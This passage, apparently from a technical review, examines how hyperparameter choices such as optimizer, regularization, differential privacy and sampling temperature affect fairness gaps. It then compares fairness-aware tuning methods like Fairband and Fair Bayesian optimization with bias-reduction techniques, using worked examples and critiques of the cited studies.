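The optimizer had the clearest effect. Tan and colleagues calculated how much five measures of performance and fairness varied with each type of setting on each of seven datasets. The optimizer produced the most variation in 23 of the 35 combinations of measure and dataset. For the gap in the table, it did so on every dataset except HAM10000.

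Each of the four optimizers had the smallest fairness gap on at least one dataset, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. On HAM10000, the average gap was 3.4 points with AdamW and 5.3 with Adagrad, but the gap with Adagrad had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The CelebA result is more convincing because SGD's gap was 1.1 points smaller than Adam's, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 for each. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that retraining with a different random seed can change measured bias dramatically, so small differences need to be checked against the variation between runs.

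Tan and colleagues recommend Adam for Fitz17k, but their averages give little reason to prefer it to SGD. The AUC was 89.6 with Adam and 89.7 with SGD. The gap was 2.3 points with Adam and 2.9 with SGD, a difference within the variation between runs.

The CelebA result also conflicts with *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, which found adaptive optimizers fairer on the same dataset. The two studies used different prediction tasks, networks and fairness measures. Imbalance could partly explain the conflict, since adaptive optimizers should help most when one group is rare, and the larger group makes up only about 58% of CelebA. But this does not fit the results on Facet, where only 24% of the people are women, yet AdamW and Adagrad had the largest gaps and Adam and SGD were almost equal. A developer would have to test several optimizers on their own dataset and choose a suitable learning rate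 for each.

Batch size had smaller and less consistent effects. On Fitz17k, raising it from 32 to 1,024 lowered the AUC from 90.6 to 87.0, but the performance gap between lighter and darker skin stayed at 2.6 to 3.2 points. On CelebA, batch size barely affected accuracy or the gap between groups.

Ordinary weight decay changed the gap by less than 0.7 points on six datasets compared with no penalty. On Waterbirds it narrowed the gap by 1.1 points, which is still within the variation between runs. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares had a much larger effect on Waterbirds, raising a score for equal error rates from 67 to 89 out of 100 but lowering accuracy from 85.6% to 77.5%. One type of bird makes up 77.8% of the test pictures, so always guessing that type would have been slightly more accurate. The network probably scored better on fairness because it made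 nearly the same prediction for every picture.

Greater depth did not reliably narrow the gap, unlike with boosted trees on Adult. The smallest network here already has more than 11 million weights, so it is unlikely to underfit as a depth-1 tree does. On Waterbirds, the same score for equal error rates rose from 67 with 18 layers to between 78 and 81 in deeper networks. But the 18-layer network scored 76 with a batch size of 128 instead of 256, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of depth came from an unusually weak baseline.

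Starting from a network already trained on other photographs usually improved overall performance, especially on the smaller datasets, but it did not consistently narrow the gap.

### Training with differential privacy

Some developers must also prevent a model from revealing information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's record can affect the result. For any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible models,

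probability with one dataset ≤ *e*^*ε* × probability with the other + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give stronger privacy. With *ε* = 5, one record can multiply the probability of a result by up to *e*⁵, or about 148, and add up to a small amount *δ*.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is a modified form of SGD. At each step, the algorithm calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, the clipping norm, which limits each record's influence. It then combines the gradients and adds random noise.

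Clipping gradients and adding noise can both do more harm to a small group. Suppose a batch has 80 people from group A, each with a gradient of length 1, and 20 from group B, each with a gradient of length 4 because the network makes larger errors for them. Suppose also that the two groups' gradients push the weights in different directions. Before clipping, the gradient lengths total 80 for each group. A clipping norm of 1 leaves group A's total at 80 but cuts group B's to 20. Noise with a typical size of 10 is then an eighth of group A's total but half of group B's.

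Earlier experiments found that under-represented groups tend to have larger gradients, according to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025). A large group can also suffer if its records are harder to learn and so produce large gradients.

The study used six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, law students' bar exam results, US employment records, CelebA and pictures of handwritten digits. For CelebA it compared people with and without glasses, and for the digits it compared the numerals 2 and 8. Demelius and colleagues first tuned an ordinary network. They then trained a private network with the same settings, and another with settings tuned for private training. For the smaller tabular datasets, they tried all 384 combinations of four learning rates, two batch sizes, four training lengths, two activation functions (which transform the output of each layer), two optimizers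 and three clipping norms.

With the ordinary network's settings, private training lowered accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four. Tuning the private network raised its accuracy on all six, but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three: Adult, COMPAS and the bar exam data. On COMPAS, it removed the extra gap that private training had caused. On the employment data, tuning improved no fairness measure.

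Demelius and colleagues also tuned for two other performance measures, each time checking several kinds of gaps between groups. In total, private training significantly worsened fairness in 29 of 65 comparisons, and tuning eliminated the damage in nine of those 29. The comparisons overlap because many involve the same networks, but they show that unfairness often remained when overall performance improved.

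Settings with similar performance could differ considerably in fairness. This was a particular problem when Demelius and colleagues reused settings that had worked well for the ordinary network, which made the private network's accuracy gap unpredictable. But the gap varied little among the most accurate private configurations, so the researchers suggest that adding fairness as a second goal would not improve the results much.

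On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, more accurate private configurations generally had smaller accuracy gaps, but tuning a random forest for accuracy on Adult widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women. These results are compatible because an accuracy gap can narrow while a gap in true positive rates widens. The noise in private training may also have made many networks so inaccurate that reducing their errors helped both groups.

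A variant of private training shortens every gradient by the same proportion, which preserves the direction of the groups' combined pull on the weights. In the example, dividing every gradient by 4 would restore the balance by leaving each group with a pull of 20, but the noise would then be half as large as either group's pull. In the experiments, the variant significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on two of the six datasets before tuning and on two after it, with only CelebA improving both times.

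The settings chosen during tuning can reveal something about the records used to choose them, so a complete privacy guarantee has to account for every configuration the developer tried. Demelius and colleagues did not include the privacy loss from tuning in their privacy budget.

### Language models

Lezane and colleagues ran a controlled test of optimizers by training a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on Wikipedia text. They treated the rarest 5% of tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model predicts) as the minority. With AdamW and Muon, the error on these tokens rose at first and then fell. With SGD, it rose throughout the experiment, even though the error on common tokens fell steadily.

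This result supports the idea that SGD neglects rare patterns. A group's names or dialect could include many rare tokens, but Lezane and colleagues did not measure how the model treated different groups of people. Training a small model from scratch is also quite different from fine-tuning a large one, which means further training an existing model for a particular job.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of size in vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and produce a written answer. They used existing models without further training and averaged the results over five of their datasets. The table lists models from the same family in order of size.

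| Family | Parameters, billions | Accuracy | Gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7; 13; 34 | 68%; 70%; 71% | 3.9; 5.7; 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7; 32; 72 | 77%; 73%; 78% | 2.9; 7.7; 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4; 12; 27 | 67%; 73%; 76% | 10.5; 2.1; 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11; 90 | 75%; 76% | 10.1; 11.1 |

The largest model in each family was the most accurate but never had the smallest gap. In Qwen and Gemma, it had a smaller gap than just one other model, which did much worse. Tan and colleagues conclude that switching families improves fairness much more than changing size. Gemma is an exception, because its gap fell by 8.4 points between the smallest and the middle model. Models of different sizes may also differ in how their developers trained them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

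How fair the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters appeared depended heavily on the choice of measure. When asked whether people in CelebA photographs had wavy hair, the model answered "yes" at rates that differed by less than one point between men and women, but its accuracy differed by 25 points. This could happen if the model answered "yes" for most people and wavy hair was much more common in one group.

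There seem to be few published experiments that isolate the effects on fairness of the settings developers usually change in language models, such as the fine-tuning learning rate and the adapter rank. The adapter rank sets the size of the small add-on that many developers train instead of changing the whole model. To isolate the effect of either setting, a researcher would have to fine-tune the same model on the same data several times, changing only that setting, and compare the results for different groups.

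Sampling temperature also lacks such tests, although it can clearly affect a gap. It controls how often a model picks a less likely word. If a model has to answer "approve" or "refuse" and gives "approve" a probability of *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability becomes

*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

In two hypothetical cases, all applicants in the same group get the same probability. In both, the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points at temperature 1.

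| Temperature | Groups at 60% and 40% | Groups at 90% and 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 100 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38 points | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 10 points | 15 points |

At a temperature close to zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, which works like a cut-off of 0.5. This turns a moderate difference between groups into complete exclusion of one group if their probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and hides the difference if they fall on the same side. An experiment with only one kind of prompt could therefore find that a lower temperature widens the gap, while an experiment with another kind finds the reverse.

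## Tuning with fairness as a goal

In the postcode example, ordinary tuning picks the less fair tree because it compares configurations only on accuracy. A developer can avoid this by also measuring the gap between groups for every configuration and considering it when choosing one. This takes little extra computation, since the gap can be calculated from the same predictions as accuracy. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap is harder.

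### Three ways to choose

Suppose a lender has trained five models and measured each on a validation set. Model E is a constant classifier that refuses everyone. The last two columns are weighted scores.

| Model | Accuracy | EOD | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 86% | 20 points | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| B | 85% | 12 points | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| C | 83% | 5 points | 89.0 | 85.4 |
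| D | 82% | 9 points | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| E | 76% | 0 points | 88.0 | 80.8 |

Tuning for accuracy alone selects model A. A weighted sum combines the two goals in one number:

score = *α* × accuracy + (1 − *α*) × (100 − EOD)

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours accuracy. Model C scores highest with *α* = 0.5 and model B with *α* = 0.8. At *α* = 0.4, model E scores highest, with 90.4 against 90.2 for model C, so a small change in the weight can lead the lender to choose a useless model.

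Tuning with a fairness constraint means setting a limit on the gap and choosing the most accurate model within that limit. A limit of 15 points gives model B, and a limit of 10 gives model C. Only model E meets a limit of 4.

The lender could also look at the whole Pareto frontier and have a person choose a model from it. Models A, B, C and E are on the frontier, but D is not, because C is both more accurate and fairer. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one point and narrows the gap by eight, while moving from C to E lowers accuracy by seven points and narrows the gap by five.

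A weighted sum can miss models on the frontier. If model B had a gap of 16 points, it would still be on the frontier, but no value of *α* would select it. The weighted sum would select model A for any *α* above about 0.83, and model C or E for any lower value. Limiting the gap to 18 points would still select model B.

Developers can combine the three approaches, as *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) does for a model that scores job candidates. The method adds the model's average error to a weighted measure of how much men's and women's scores differ, and tunes the model separately for each of several weights. It then finds the Pareto frontier of the resulting models and limits their error. It limits error instead of unfairness because the training labels are biased, so a fairer model has to depart from them somewhat. The limit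 keeps that departure reasonable.

All three approaches require someone to choose which gap to measure. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) conclude that software cannot make such decisions for people. They point out, for example, that someone who aims for equal error rates implicitly accepts any bias in the recorded outcomes.

### Early searches with four goals

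Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Fairness*, describe their work as the first use of hyperparameter tuning to make software fairer. Their search method, FLASH, first tests a few random configurations. For each goal, it trains a small decision tree that predicts a configuration's score from its settings. It uses these trees to pick the most promising untested configuration, tests it, records the result and repeats.

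FLASH optimized for four goals: a high true positive rate, a low false positive rate, a low AOD and a low EOD. The table shows the results for logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute.

| | Default | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 42% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 1% |
| AOD | 31 points | 3 points |
| EOD | 49 points | 5 points |

The tuned model misses 96% of the high earners, though Chakraborty and colleagues call the loss in true positive rate "minor damage". Its rates imply an accuracy of about 76%, no better than a constant classifier's, compared with about 80% for the default model.

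The choice of goals helps to explain this result. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone scores perfectly on three of the four goals and poorly only on the true positive rate. On Adult, the search reached the same true and false positive rates when its only goals were AOD and EOD, so adding the two performance goals did not help preserve the model's usefulness.

Tuning had less effect elsewhere. On COMPAS, it lowered logistic regression's EOD by race from 34 to 23 points but left the gap by sex unchanged. For a single decision tree, it changed nothing on Adult or COMPAS.

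A year later, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, added a step before tuning to remove training records that they suspected of causing bias. Fairway works as follows:

1. Divide the training records by group, for example into men and women.
2. Train a separate logistic regression on each group.
3. Run both models on every training record, and delete the records on which they disagree.
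4. Train a new model on the remaining records.
5. Tune its settings with a version of FLASH that pursues the same four goals.

On Adult, with men and women as the groups, the third step removed 12.6% of the records. The complete method reduced EOD from 30 to 3 points but also cut the true positive rate from 42% to 24%. With groups defined by race, EOD fell from 12 to 3 points and the true positive rate fell less, from 42% to 38%. On COMPAS, also by race, Fairway increased EOD from 9 to 13 points.

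Chakraborty and colleagues also tested record deletion and tuning separately. Deleting records generally improved fairness more, while tuning did as well or better on true and false positive rates. Fairway's benefits therefore do not all come from hyperparameters. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found that Fairway's results got much worse when they added three more settings to tune, so its search may also depend on choosing those settings carefully.

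The deletion rule treats disagreement between the two models as a sign of biased labels. It does not check a record's own label, so it can delete correctly labelled records along with mislabelled ones. In the postcode example, the model for group A would approve high earners and the model for group B would refuse them, so Fairway would delete every high earner. Only unqualified applicants would remain, and a new model trained on them would refuse everyone.

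On the real datasets, the rule never removed more than about 16% of the training records. If it would remove too many, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest keeping the records and giving each the most common label among similar records, but they did not test this.

### Fair Bayesian optimization

When a law or company policy sets the largest acceptable gap, a search does not have to explore the whole frontier. *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this situation. Bayesian optimization uses the configurations tested so far to estimate how well an untested one will perform and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tests the configuration with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far.

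The fair version makes a second set of estimates for the gap between groups. It chooses the next configuration by maximizing

expected improvement × probability that the gap is within the limit

Suppose one configuration has an expected improvement of 2 points of accuracy and a 10% chance of meeting the limit, while another has 0.5 points and a 90% chance. Multiplying these figures gives scores of 0.2 and 0.45, so the search tests the second. Until the search finds a configuration that meets the limit, it tests whichever one is most likely to do so, regardless of accuracy.

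Perrone and colleagues use random forests that predict reoffending to show how tuning can improve fairness. One configuration had an accuracy of 0.69 and an unfairness of 0.13. Another had an accuracy of 0.67 and an unfairness of 0.04, which is about 70% less unfairness for a two-point loss in accuracy. Both configurations came from a random sample, so they show that fairer settings existed, but the new search method did not find them.

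In one experiment from an earlier preprint of *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone and colleagues tuned a random forest on Adult and required the selection rates of men and women to differ by no more than 5 points. In the run they illustrate, ordinary Bayesian optimization got stuck among accurate but unfair configurations and never met the limit. Random search met it, but with an accuracy of only about 76.3%, which a constant classifier would also achieve. Fair Bayesian optimization found a more accurate forest within the limit. On average, it reached its best result five times as fast as random search.

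The method can also enforce several limits at once. In another experiment on Adult, Perrone and colleagues limited the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate to 5 points each, and the forest lost relatively little accuracy. But they used 70% of the records for training and the other 30% both to choose configurations and to report results, so some of the chosen configurations may have looked better than they were.

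They then measured which settings most affected the gap in selection rates, and found that these were usually the ones that control regularization, such as maximum depth for random forests and penalty strength for a linear model. They suggest that regularization helps by shrinking the weight on the protected attribute, which their models could use. If sex has a small weight, changing people's sex in the data moves few scores across the cut-off.

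This seems to conflict with the evidence that strong regularization makes models underestimate small groups. Both can be true, because a heavily regularized model may select almost nobody from any group. Its selection rates would then be nearly equal, even though it missed most of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group. A developer who limits the gap in selection rates should therefore also check true positive rates.

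The method is available in AutoGluon, an open-source tuning library. Amazon Science's *AWS releases code to help reduce bias in machine learning models* demonstrates it on German Credit, limiting the difference in selection rates between foreign and local workers to one percentage point. German Credit has only 1,000 records, so such a strict limit is hard to verify. If a developer held out 300 records and the two groups were equal in size, one changed decision would move a group's selection rate by about 0.7 points, and in a smaller group it could break the limit.

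### Fairband and the automatic weight

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, used a weighted sum instead of a constraint, so that a developer need not know in advance what level of fairness is achievable. They adapted three common search methods:

- FairRS is random search that selects the configuration with the best weighted score.
- FairTPE compares the settings of high-scoring configurations with those of low-scoring ones, and tries more settings like the former.
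- Fairband tests many configurations cheaply and spends more computation on the promising ones.

Fairband relies on successive halving. The original version trains every configuration on a small budget, discards the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest and repeats until one remains. Cruz and colleagues kept the best third each time and tripled the budget, which they measured as a share of the training data.

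| Round | Configurations | Share of training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 27 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

Each round uses about as much data as training one configuration in full, so the search compares 81 configurations with the data needed to fully train five. But a configuration that would do well with all the data may do badly with 1.2% of it. Fairband therefore repeats the process, each time starting with fewer configurations and more data for each, until the last run trains five configurations on all the data. In total it samples 143 configurations, whereas random search could fully train only 24 on the budget that Cruz and colleagues allowed.

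Fairness rankings can also change as the training data grow. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that performance on bank fraud data rose sharply during the first set of rounds while fairness fell sharply. A configuration that looks fair after the first round may not have learned much yet.

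By default, the three methods give performance and fairness equal weight. Fairband also has an automatic variant, which recalculates the weight on performance after each round:

*α* = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5

Both averages cover the models in that round and lie between 0 and 1. If average fairness is 0.3 and average performance is 0.6, the weight on performance, *α*, is 0.35 and fairness gets the remaining 0.65. If the models are fair but perform badly, the rule gives performance more weight. To choose the final model, the variant uses the averages over all the configurations it sampled.

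The rule saves the developer from picking a weight, but it doesn't account for the cost of missing a fraud or wrongly blocking a customer. The resulting weight also depends on how the developer measures fairness. With false positive rates of 20% and 10%, the ratio gives a fairness of 0.5, while subtracting the 10-point difference from 1 gives 0.9. If every model had these rates, switching from the ratio to the difference would raise *α* by 0.2 without changing any predictions.

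### The bank-account fraud case

Cruz and colleagues tested these methods on more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, collected over six months. About 1% were fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while blocking no more than 5% of honest applicants. The fairness measure was the predictive equality ratio across age groups.

They ran each search method 15 times with the same computing budget. Each search used validation data to compare configurations and set the cut-off. Cruz and colleagues then evaluated the selected models on separate test data, with these average results:

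| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| FairRS | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| FairTPE | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Fairband, equal weights | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Fairband, automatic weight | 64.0% | 74.2% |

Hyperband is the ordinary version of Fairband and optimizes only for performance. The automatic variant of Fairband had a fairness ratio of 74.2%, compared with 35.2% for Hyperband, but caught 64.0% of fraud rather than 68.4%. If the bank wrongly blocked 10% of honest applicants in the worst-treated age group, it would wrongly block about 3.5% in the best-treated group with Hyperband and 7.4% with the Fairband variant.

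Cruz and colleagues estimate that the automatic variant's models would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants each month than Hyperband's. In the same data, the bank receives about 83,000 applications a month, 1% of them fraudulent, so the 4.4-percentage-point drop in the share of fraud detected would mean roughly 37 more missed frauds a month.

The 411 approvals are probably not a net gain for honest applicants as a whole. A bank that wants to catch as much fraud as possible will set its cut-off close to the 5% limit with either model, so it will block about the same number of honest applicants. Most of the benefit to older applicants would then come from blocking more honest younger ones, though that may well be fairer.

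Of the three searches that ignored fairness, TPE and Hyperband caught slightly more fraud on the validation data than random search (68.7% and 68.4%, against 67.8%), but their models were less fair, with ratios of 30.5% and 32.3% against 42.2%. Cruz and colleagues conclude that developers who tune only for performance unknowingly favour less fair models.

The same pattern appeared on three public datasets. In the table, precision is the measure of performance. The fairness ratio compares false positive rates for COMPAS and true positive rates for Adult and Donors Choose, a dataset of school projects seeking donations.

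| Dataset | Groups | Precision: Hyperband; automatic Fairband | Fairness ratio: Hyperband; automatic Fairband |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Sex | 99.0%; 91.6% | 54.1%; 90.9% |
| COMPAS | Race | 73.6%; 70.1% | 51.2%; 90.0% |
| Donors Choose | School poverty | 53.6%; 50.7% | 35.0%; 86.5% |

This pattern does not always hold. In Borza and colleagues' experiments on Adult, more complex boosted trees were generally both more accurate and fairer. Cruz and colleagues used Adult for a different task, identifying people with low incomes for an imaginary aid programme that reaches half of them.

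The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In the 2020 version of the fraud experiment, the automatic variant reached almost the same fairness ratio, 74.9%, but Hyperband's ratio was higher, at 43.9%. The improvement was therefore 71% instead of 111%, and the relative loss in fraud caught was 9% instead of 6%.

Separate test data was especially important for COMPAS, the smallest dataset. In the 2020 version, Cruz and colleagues set the cut-off to give a false positive rate of 2%, which leaves few false positives to compare. The automatic variant's fairness ratio fell from 97.0% on the validation data to 41.6% on the test data. In the 2021 version, they used a rate of 10%, and the ratio fell only from 95.8% to 90.0%.

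These gains come partly from choices other than hyperparameters in the narrow sense. The searches also covered five types of model: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, neural networks and LightGBM, a fast form of gradient boosting. In the fraud case, they included the option of discarding honest applications from the training data until fraud made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the records. At 20%, only about 4 of every 99 honest applications remain, which changes what a model can learn about honest applicants in each age group.

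Cruz and colleagues found that different types of model tended to have different combinations of fairness and performance, though they did not measure how much each kind of choice contributed. LightGBM usually offered the best trade-offs on the fraud data, while neural networks and decision trees did so on Adult. A bank that must keep its existing type of model and training data might therefore gain less from tuning.

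### Searching over data and settings together

In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used an automated search to select the training records, features, model type and model settings. They compared a search for performance alone with one that weighted performance at 0.8 and fairness at 0.2. Half of the performance score was the true positive rate, which they included to prevent the search from succeeding by predicting the negative outcome for everyone.

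On average across three datasets, their fairness measures improved by 14.5% and their performance measures fell by 9.4%. The search with a fairness goal also used 36% less data and chose simple models, such as logistic regression, more often. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Relative change | Adult | Credit card default | Bank Marketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in selection rates | −4% | −30% | −29% |
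| True positive rate | −5% | −29% | −19% |

The gap shrank most where the true positive rate also fell most. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models that make fewer positive predictions for everyone. If two groups' selection rates fall from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%, the gap halves, but the first group is still twice as likely to be selected.

Simões and Correia measured the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all combinations of protected attributes, such as age, race and sex. This can reveal problems that a comparison by sex alone would miss, but very small groups can dominate the result. If a group contains only one person with a positive outcome, its true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%. This may explain why the gap in error rates on Adult was 99 points without the fairness goal and still 97 points with it.

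d'Aloisio, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, kept to random forests and left the final choice to a person. Each candidate in their search consists of five forest settings and a percentage of the protected attribute's values to flip in the training data, for example by recording a man as a woman. The search has two goals: high accuracy and a small gap in selection rates.

The search begins with 50 random candidates and runs for 25 generations. In each generation, it keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs, combines parts of them to make new ones and randomly changes some of the new candidates' values. It then returns the Pareto frontier, from which a bank, for example, could choose the model that best suits its needs.

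Flipping values of the protected attribute weakens its link to the outcome. If the search flips half of them at random, the column no longer carries information about a person's sex, although other features still may. If it flips all of them, the forest learns men's outcomes under the label "woman" and then applies that pattern to women in the unchanged test data.

The lowest percentage the search can choose is 10%, so every candidate includes some flipping. FairRF's results therefore cannot show what tuning the forest would achieve on the original data. For comparison, d'Aloisio and colleagues tuned an ordinary forest on unchanged data. The FairRF figures in the table are averages over the frontier, and both comparisons are by sex.

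| | Adult: ordinary forest | Adult: FairRF | COMPAS: ordinary forest | COMPAS: FairRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| Gap in selection rates | 19.1 points | 16.4 points | 17.0 points | 8.8 points |
| EOD | 8.0 points | 9.4 points | 11.7 points | 4.0 points |

FairRF improved all three measures on COMPAS. On Adult, it narrowed the gap in selection rates, which was one of its goals, but slightly widened EOD. The ordinary forest may also have been a weak baseline, since its accuracy on Adult is about the same as that of the default forest in Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues' study, where the best configurations reached 85.7%.

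d'Aloisio and colleagues also report that FairRF had lower recall, another name for the true positive rate, than the ordinary models. This may be an artefact of how they averaged recall over the two outcomes. For every ordinary model in their results, recall equals accuracy exactly, which happens when the average gives each outcome a weight in proportion to its frequency. FairRF's recall does not equal its accuracy, so its average must use different weights, and the two sets of figures are not comparable.

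The paper is also inconsistent about whether FairRF scored candidates on the validation set or the test set during its search. If it used the test set, the reported results are too optimistic.

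## Tuning compared with dedicated bias-reduction methods

Researchers have developed many methods specifically to reduce bias. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, sort them into three families:

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight.
- In-processing changes the training objective, either by limiting the gap between groups or by adding a penalty for it.
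- Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its predictions, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

Developers can combine tuning with any of these bias-reduction methods, so it matters both whether tuning alone works as well as they do and how much it adds to them.

### Exponentiated gradient and group-specific cut-offs

Exponentiated gradient is an in-processing method that works with most learning algorithms. If the goal is a small EOD, it goes through these steps:

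1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure the gap in true positive rates.
2. Put a price on the gap. Approving a qualified person from the disadvantaged group now earns extra credit in training, and approving one from the other group earns less.
3. Train a new model with these prices, then raise them if the gap remains or lower them if it has reversed.
4. After many rounds, give each of the trained models a probability. For each applicant, draw one model at random and use its decision.

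In the degree example, a tree with a maximum depth of 1 can split on income or on whether the applicant has a degree, but not both. The income tree approves 88% of qualified applicants in group A and none in group B. The degree tree approves 52% in group A and 75% in group B. If the lender uses the degree tree for a randomly chosen 79% of decisions and the income tree for the rest, both groups have a true positive rate of 59%. Two applicants with identical records may then get different answers because they may be assessed by different trees.

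Group-specific cut-offs are a form of post-processing in which the lender keeps the income tree but lowers the cut-off for group B. Everyone in group B has the same score, 0.24, so with a lower cut-off the lender would approve them all. To match group A's rate of 88%, the lender has to approve 88% of group B, chosen by lottery.

The table shows the most accurate way each method can close the gap, assuming training always finds the best tree for the current penalties.

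| Depth | Method | True positive rates, A and B | EOD | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 88%; 0% | 88 points | 83% |
| 1 | Exponentiated gradient | 59%; 59% | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | Group-specific cut-offs | 88%; 88% | 0 | 76% |
| 2 | None | 96%; 75% | 21 points | 90% |
| 2 | Exponentiated gradient | 75%; 75% | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | Group-specific cut-offs | 75%; 75% | 0 | 81% |

Both methods close the gap completely, while extra depth leaves a gap of 21 points. But the depth-1 lottery approves about 176 people in group B, only 53 of them qualified. Extra depth lets the tree distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, which neither method can do. At depth 2, the two methods close the remaining gap by refusing qualified applicants in group A, without benefiting group B. A lender that wanted no gap would still do better to start from the deeper tree.

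### Parfait-ML against exponentiated gradient and Fairway

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues compared their tuning tool, Parfait-ML, with exponentiated gradient on 24 pairings of algorithm and task, allowing about six minutes for each. They report that tuning lowered EOD in 23 cases and exponentiated gradient in 18. Their published averages show decreases in 22 and 16 cases, respectively, and in two further cases the default gap was already zero. By their count, tuning reduced accuracy in one case and exponentiated gradient in 11.

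Many of these cases involve COMPAS, where the data probably leaked the outcome, or models that may approve everyone. Nine pairings avoid both problems. Each cell gives accuracy and then EOD in points.

| Algorithm and task | Default | Exponentiated gradient | Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, Adult by sex | 80.5%; 9.7 | 80.5%; 0.8 | 80.2%; 0.1 |
| Logistic regression, Adult by race | 80.5%; 9.9 | 79.6%; 3.5 | 80.2%; 1.1 |
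| Logistic regression, German Credit | 74.4%; 17.1 | 74.5%; 25.0 | 75.2%; 0.6 |
| Random forest, Adult by sex | 84.0%; 5.4 | 79.0%; 5.4 | 84.0%; 5.0 |
| Random forest, Adult by race | 84.0%; 8.6 | 79.8%; 0.3 | 84.7%; 4.5 |
| Random forest, German Credit | 74.0%; 11.6 | 70.4%; 8.3 | 78.1%; 0.1 |
| Random forest, Bank Marketing | 89.9%; 1.2 | 79.0%; 3.6 | 89.9%; 0.1 |
| Decision tree, Adult by sex | 80.2%; 3.3 | 82.6%; 2.1 | 79.9%; 0.2 |
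| Decision tree, Adult by race | 80.2%; 7.2 | 83.0%; 7.5 | 80.7%; 0.2 |

Tuning left the smaller gap in eight of the nine cases. The exception is the random forest on Adult by race, where exponentiated gradient almost closed the gap but lowered accuracy by four points.

The comparison gives tuning an advantage, though. Exponentiated gradient is designed to close the gap on the training records, but the result may not carry over to new people. Parfait-ML measured each configuration's gap on the held-out records, picked a configuration with a small gap, and reported that same gap. On a dataset as small as German Credit, that gap may be near zero partly by luck.

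Exponentiated gradient also did suspiciously badly with random forests. On Bank Marketing, it produced a forest that was 79.0% accurate and had a wider gap than the default. A constant classifier would be about 88% accurate, with no gap. A method that searches for the most accurate model within a fairness limit should not produce one that is both less accurate and less fair than a constant classifier, so it may have been badly set up for forests or stopped too early.

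Combining the two methods gave mixed results. For the random forest on Adult by sex, neither method alone reduced EOD much, but together they reduced it to 0.1 points. Accuracy with both methods was 79.4%, compared with 84.0% for tuning alone.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also report that their search beat Fairway in six of 12 comparisons and lost in two. This is weak evidence about how tuning compares with other methods, because they compared their search with FLASH, Fairway's own tuning step. The result shows that one search did better than another within time limits of 2.5 to 129 seconds.

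In their bank-account fraud case, Cruz and colleagues added exponentiated gradient to the options their search could choose. Only one model trained this way reached the Pareto frontier. The bank's need for a fixed false positive rate may have put the method at a disadvantage, since moving a model's cut-off after training can undo fairness achieved during training.

### Eight methods on 64 cases

Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, ran a broader comparison that included Parfait-ML among the existing methods. They took 16 models published by users on Kaggle, a data-science website, and tried to make each one fairer by each of four measures, giving 64 cases. The models predict outcomes in the Adult, Bank Marketing, German Credit and Titanic passenger datasets.

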